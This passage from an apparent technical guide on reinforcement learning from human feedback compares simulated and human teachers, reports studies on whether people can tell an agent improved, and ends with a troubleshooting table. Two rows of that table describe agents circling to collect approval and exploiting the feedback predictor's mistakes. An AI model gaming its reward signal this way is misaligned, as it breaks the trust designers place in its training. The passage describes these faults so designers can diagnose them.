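Scores of 6 and 6.5 give a label of 0.92, while scores of 2 and 8 give 0.992. The predictor therefore learns a little less from pairs with close scores, where a person is most likely to have the order wrong. The formula adjusts for the gap between two scores, but it is the same for careful and careless teachers.

In the main experiments, a program scored each episode by its true task reward, with random noise added. Adaptive labels did better than fixed ones in both tasks tested when the noise was moderate, but in only one when it was heavy. In a later test by Liu and colleagues, a few people successfully trained a simulated robot to press a button, which took about 300 scores. The paper gives their number as two in one place and four in another. Nobody trained the robot with fixed labels for comparison, so the benefit of adaptive labels has been shown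 only with a program providing the scores.

### Why simulated teachers mislead

A simulated teacher usually applies one rule, never tires, and doesn't adjust its feedback to how the agent has been behaving. Each of these can distort results.

A teacher's consistent mistakes do more harm than random ones, and the overall accuracy of the labels doesn't reveal them. Suppose an agent receives 11 labels in each of 25 situations, and 80% of all the labels are right. If the teacher is a program that makes errors at random, most of the 11 labels will be right in almost 99% of situations, so the agent will probably end with no mistakes. If the teacher is a person who is always right in 20 situations and always wrong in the other five, the agent will end with five mistakes however many labels it gets. Adding random noise to a program's labels therefore does little to make them resemble a person's.

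A program's consistency can also make it a worse teacher than a person. In Yu and colleagues' Pac-Man experiment, volunteers trained better agents than the program did. The program had learned one way of winning and punished every move that departed from it, including moves from other winning strategies. The volunteers could approve of several strategies.

Simulated teachers never tire, which makes slow methods look practical. *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) points out that they also never get frustrated or confused, so a learning curve can't show that people would hate using the system. In simulation, a method that needs 5,000 signals may take only a few seconds more computing time than one that needs 500, but with human teachers the slower method may never finish.

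A simulated teacher that runs a fixed program doesn't respond to changes in the agent's behaviour. It never gives weaker praise because the agent has improved, so it can't trigger the fault that made TAMER's robot abandon correct behaviour. The simulated teacher in *DQN-TAMER* gave late feedback and sometimes none, but it too judged each step in isolation. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), a study of AI assistants, had the same problem. Its simulated users lost patience according to a simple rule, but real people answered fewer questions from the trained assistant than from its rival, an effect the rule wasn't designed to capture. The proposed explanation is that people stop once they feel they have said enough.

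The error can go in either direction. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), comparisons made by people were between half as efficient and just as efficient as simulated ones, depending on the task. On one task people did better, apparently because the researchers had asked them to favour robots that stood upright. Each human result came from a single run. The difficulty of the task also matters. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that reward shaping worked for all kinds of users on a grid but was ineffective in Infinite Mario, even with expert teachers.

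### What they are still good for

Simulated teachers remain the best way to find out whether an algorithm works before asking people to spend time training it. They can supply hundreds of runs and teach every algorithm in the same way. *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019) used them for these reasons, and to vary the rate of wrong feedback precisely. Designers can also use them to introduce one human fault at a time, as Li and colleagues did with distraction. The most useful faults to add are those that random noise leaves out, such as stopping after the third game, lowering every score as the agent improves, or always being wrong about one part of the task.

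A simulated teacher can also be checked directly against people. *TellOnce* (2026), a study of coding assistants, compares its simulated users with 790 moments from the work of five AI researchers. The researcher had corrected the assistant in 357 of these and let it continue in 433. The comparison tests whether a simulated user intervenes when the researcher did, stays silent when the researcher did, and objects to the same thing. The simulated users identified the preference behind a correction about 67% of the time. For signed feedback, the designer could record a few short sessions with people, run the simulated teacher on the same recordings, and compare when each approves, disapproves or stays silent, and how this changes over the session.

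*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* supports using simulated users and real people in turn. Strategies learned from its imperfect simulated users still transferred to real people, whose behaviour then suggested how to improve the simulation.

### Can teachers tell whether the agent improved?

When there is no reliable task reward, the designer may have to ask the teacher whether training helped. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested how well people can answer. In the study, 280 participants watched an agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid, and corrected its moves. The software then replaced the agent's policy with whichever of several ready-made policies best matched the corrections, and participants decided whether to keep the new policy. They completed five rounds of this process.

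One group received only a notice that the agent had changed, and had to accept the change. The other three groups saw the old and new policies side by side, one on the board they had just corrected, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

Feedback often failed to improve the agent. In the group that had to accept every change, only 65% of updates raised the agent's average score across 18 boards. People who saw the familiar board recognised 42.0% of the harmful updates, although the researchers had warned everyone that an update could make the agent worse. People who saw the board with the biggest difference recognised 72.7%. They also finished with better agents, averaging 9.77 points compared with 8.11 for the group that had to accept every change.

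People who saw the familiar board still gave their explanation higher ratings for how well it showed the effect of their feedback, and they were better at judging whether the agent had improved on that board. A teacher's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that the agent is better.

Solomon and colleagues used corrections instead of approval and disapproval, and swapped policies instead of training one, so the exact percentages may not apply here. Another practical obstacle is that their software needed the true scoring rule to find the most revealing board, and a designer who has that rule can measure the improvement directly. A designer without it could show situations in which the two policies most often choose different actions, though the study did not test this.

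### Symptoms, causes and checks

Several faults can produce the same symptom, so the designer should make one change at a time and repeat the test with β at zero.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent paces or circles and collects approval | Feedback adds up to a positive total around a loop | Add up the predicted feedback around the loop |
| Good scores with guidance, poor scores without it | The agent has not yet learned from the task reward | Restore the earlier β, train longer and test again |
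| The score collapses well after the teacher leaves | Old bonuses remain in the action values or the replay buffer | Inspect the stored rewards and compare with action biasing |
| The agent abandons a correct move after mild praise | The predictor reads weaker praise as a lower value | Compare its prediction before and after the signal |
| Feedback stops while the agent is still poor | The teacher is bored, discouraged or easily satisfied | Ask the teacher, and note when the last signal came |
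| Plenty of feedback but no improvement | The teacher is distracted, or is judging unhelpful situations | Relabel the same situations with a fixed rule and retrain |
| Predicted feedback rises while task reward falls | The agent is exploiting the predictor's mistakes | Have a person judge the newest behaviour |
| Success with a program, failure with people | Human errors are systematic, late or dependent on the agent | Add these faults to the program one at a time |
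| A good average, but some agents are useless | The method depends on who teaches | Plot each teacher's agent separately |
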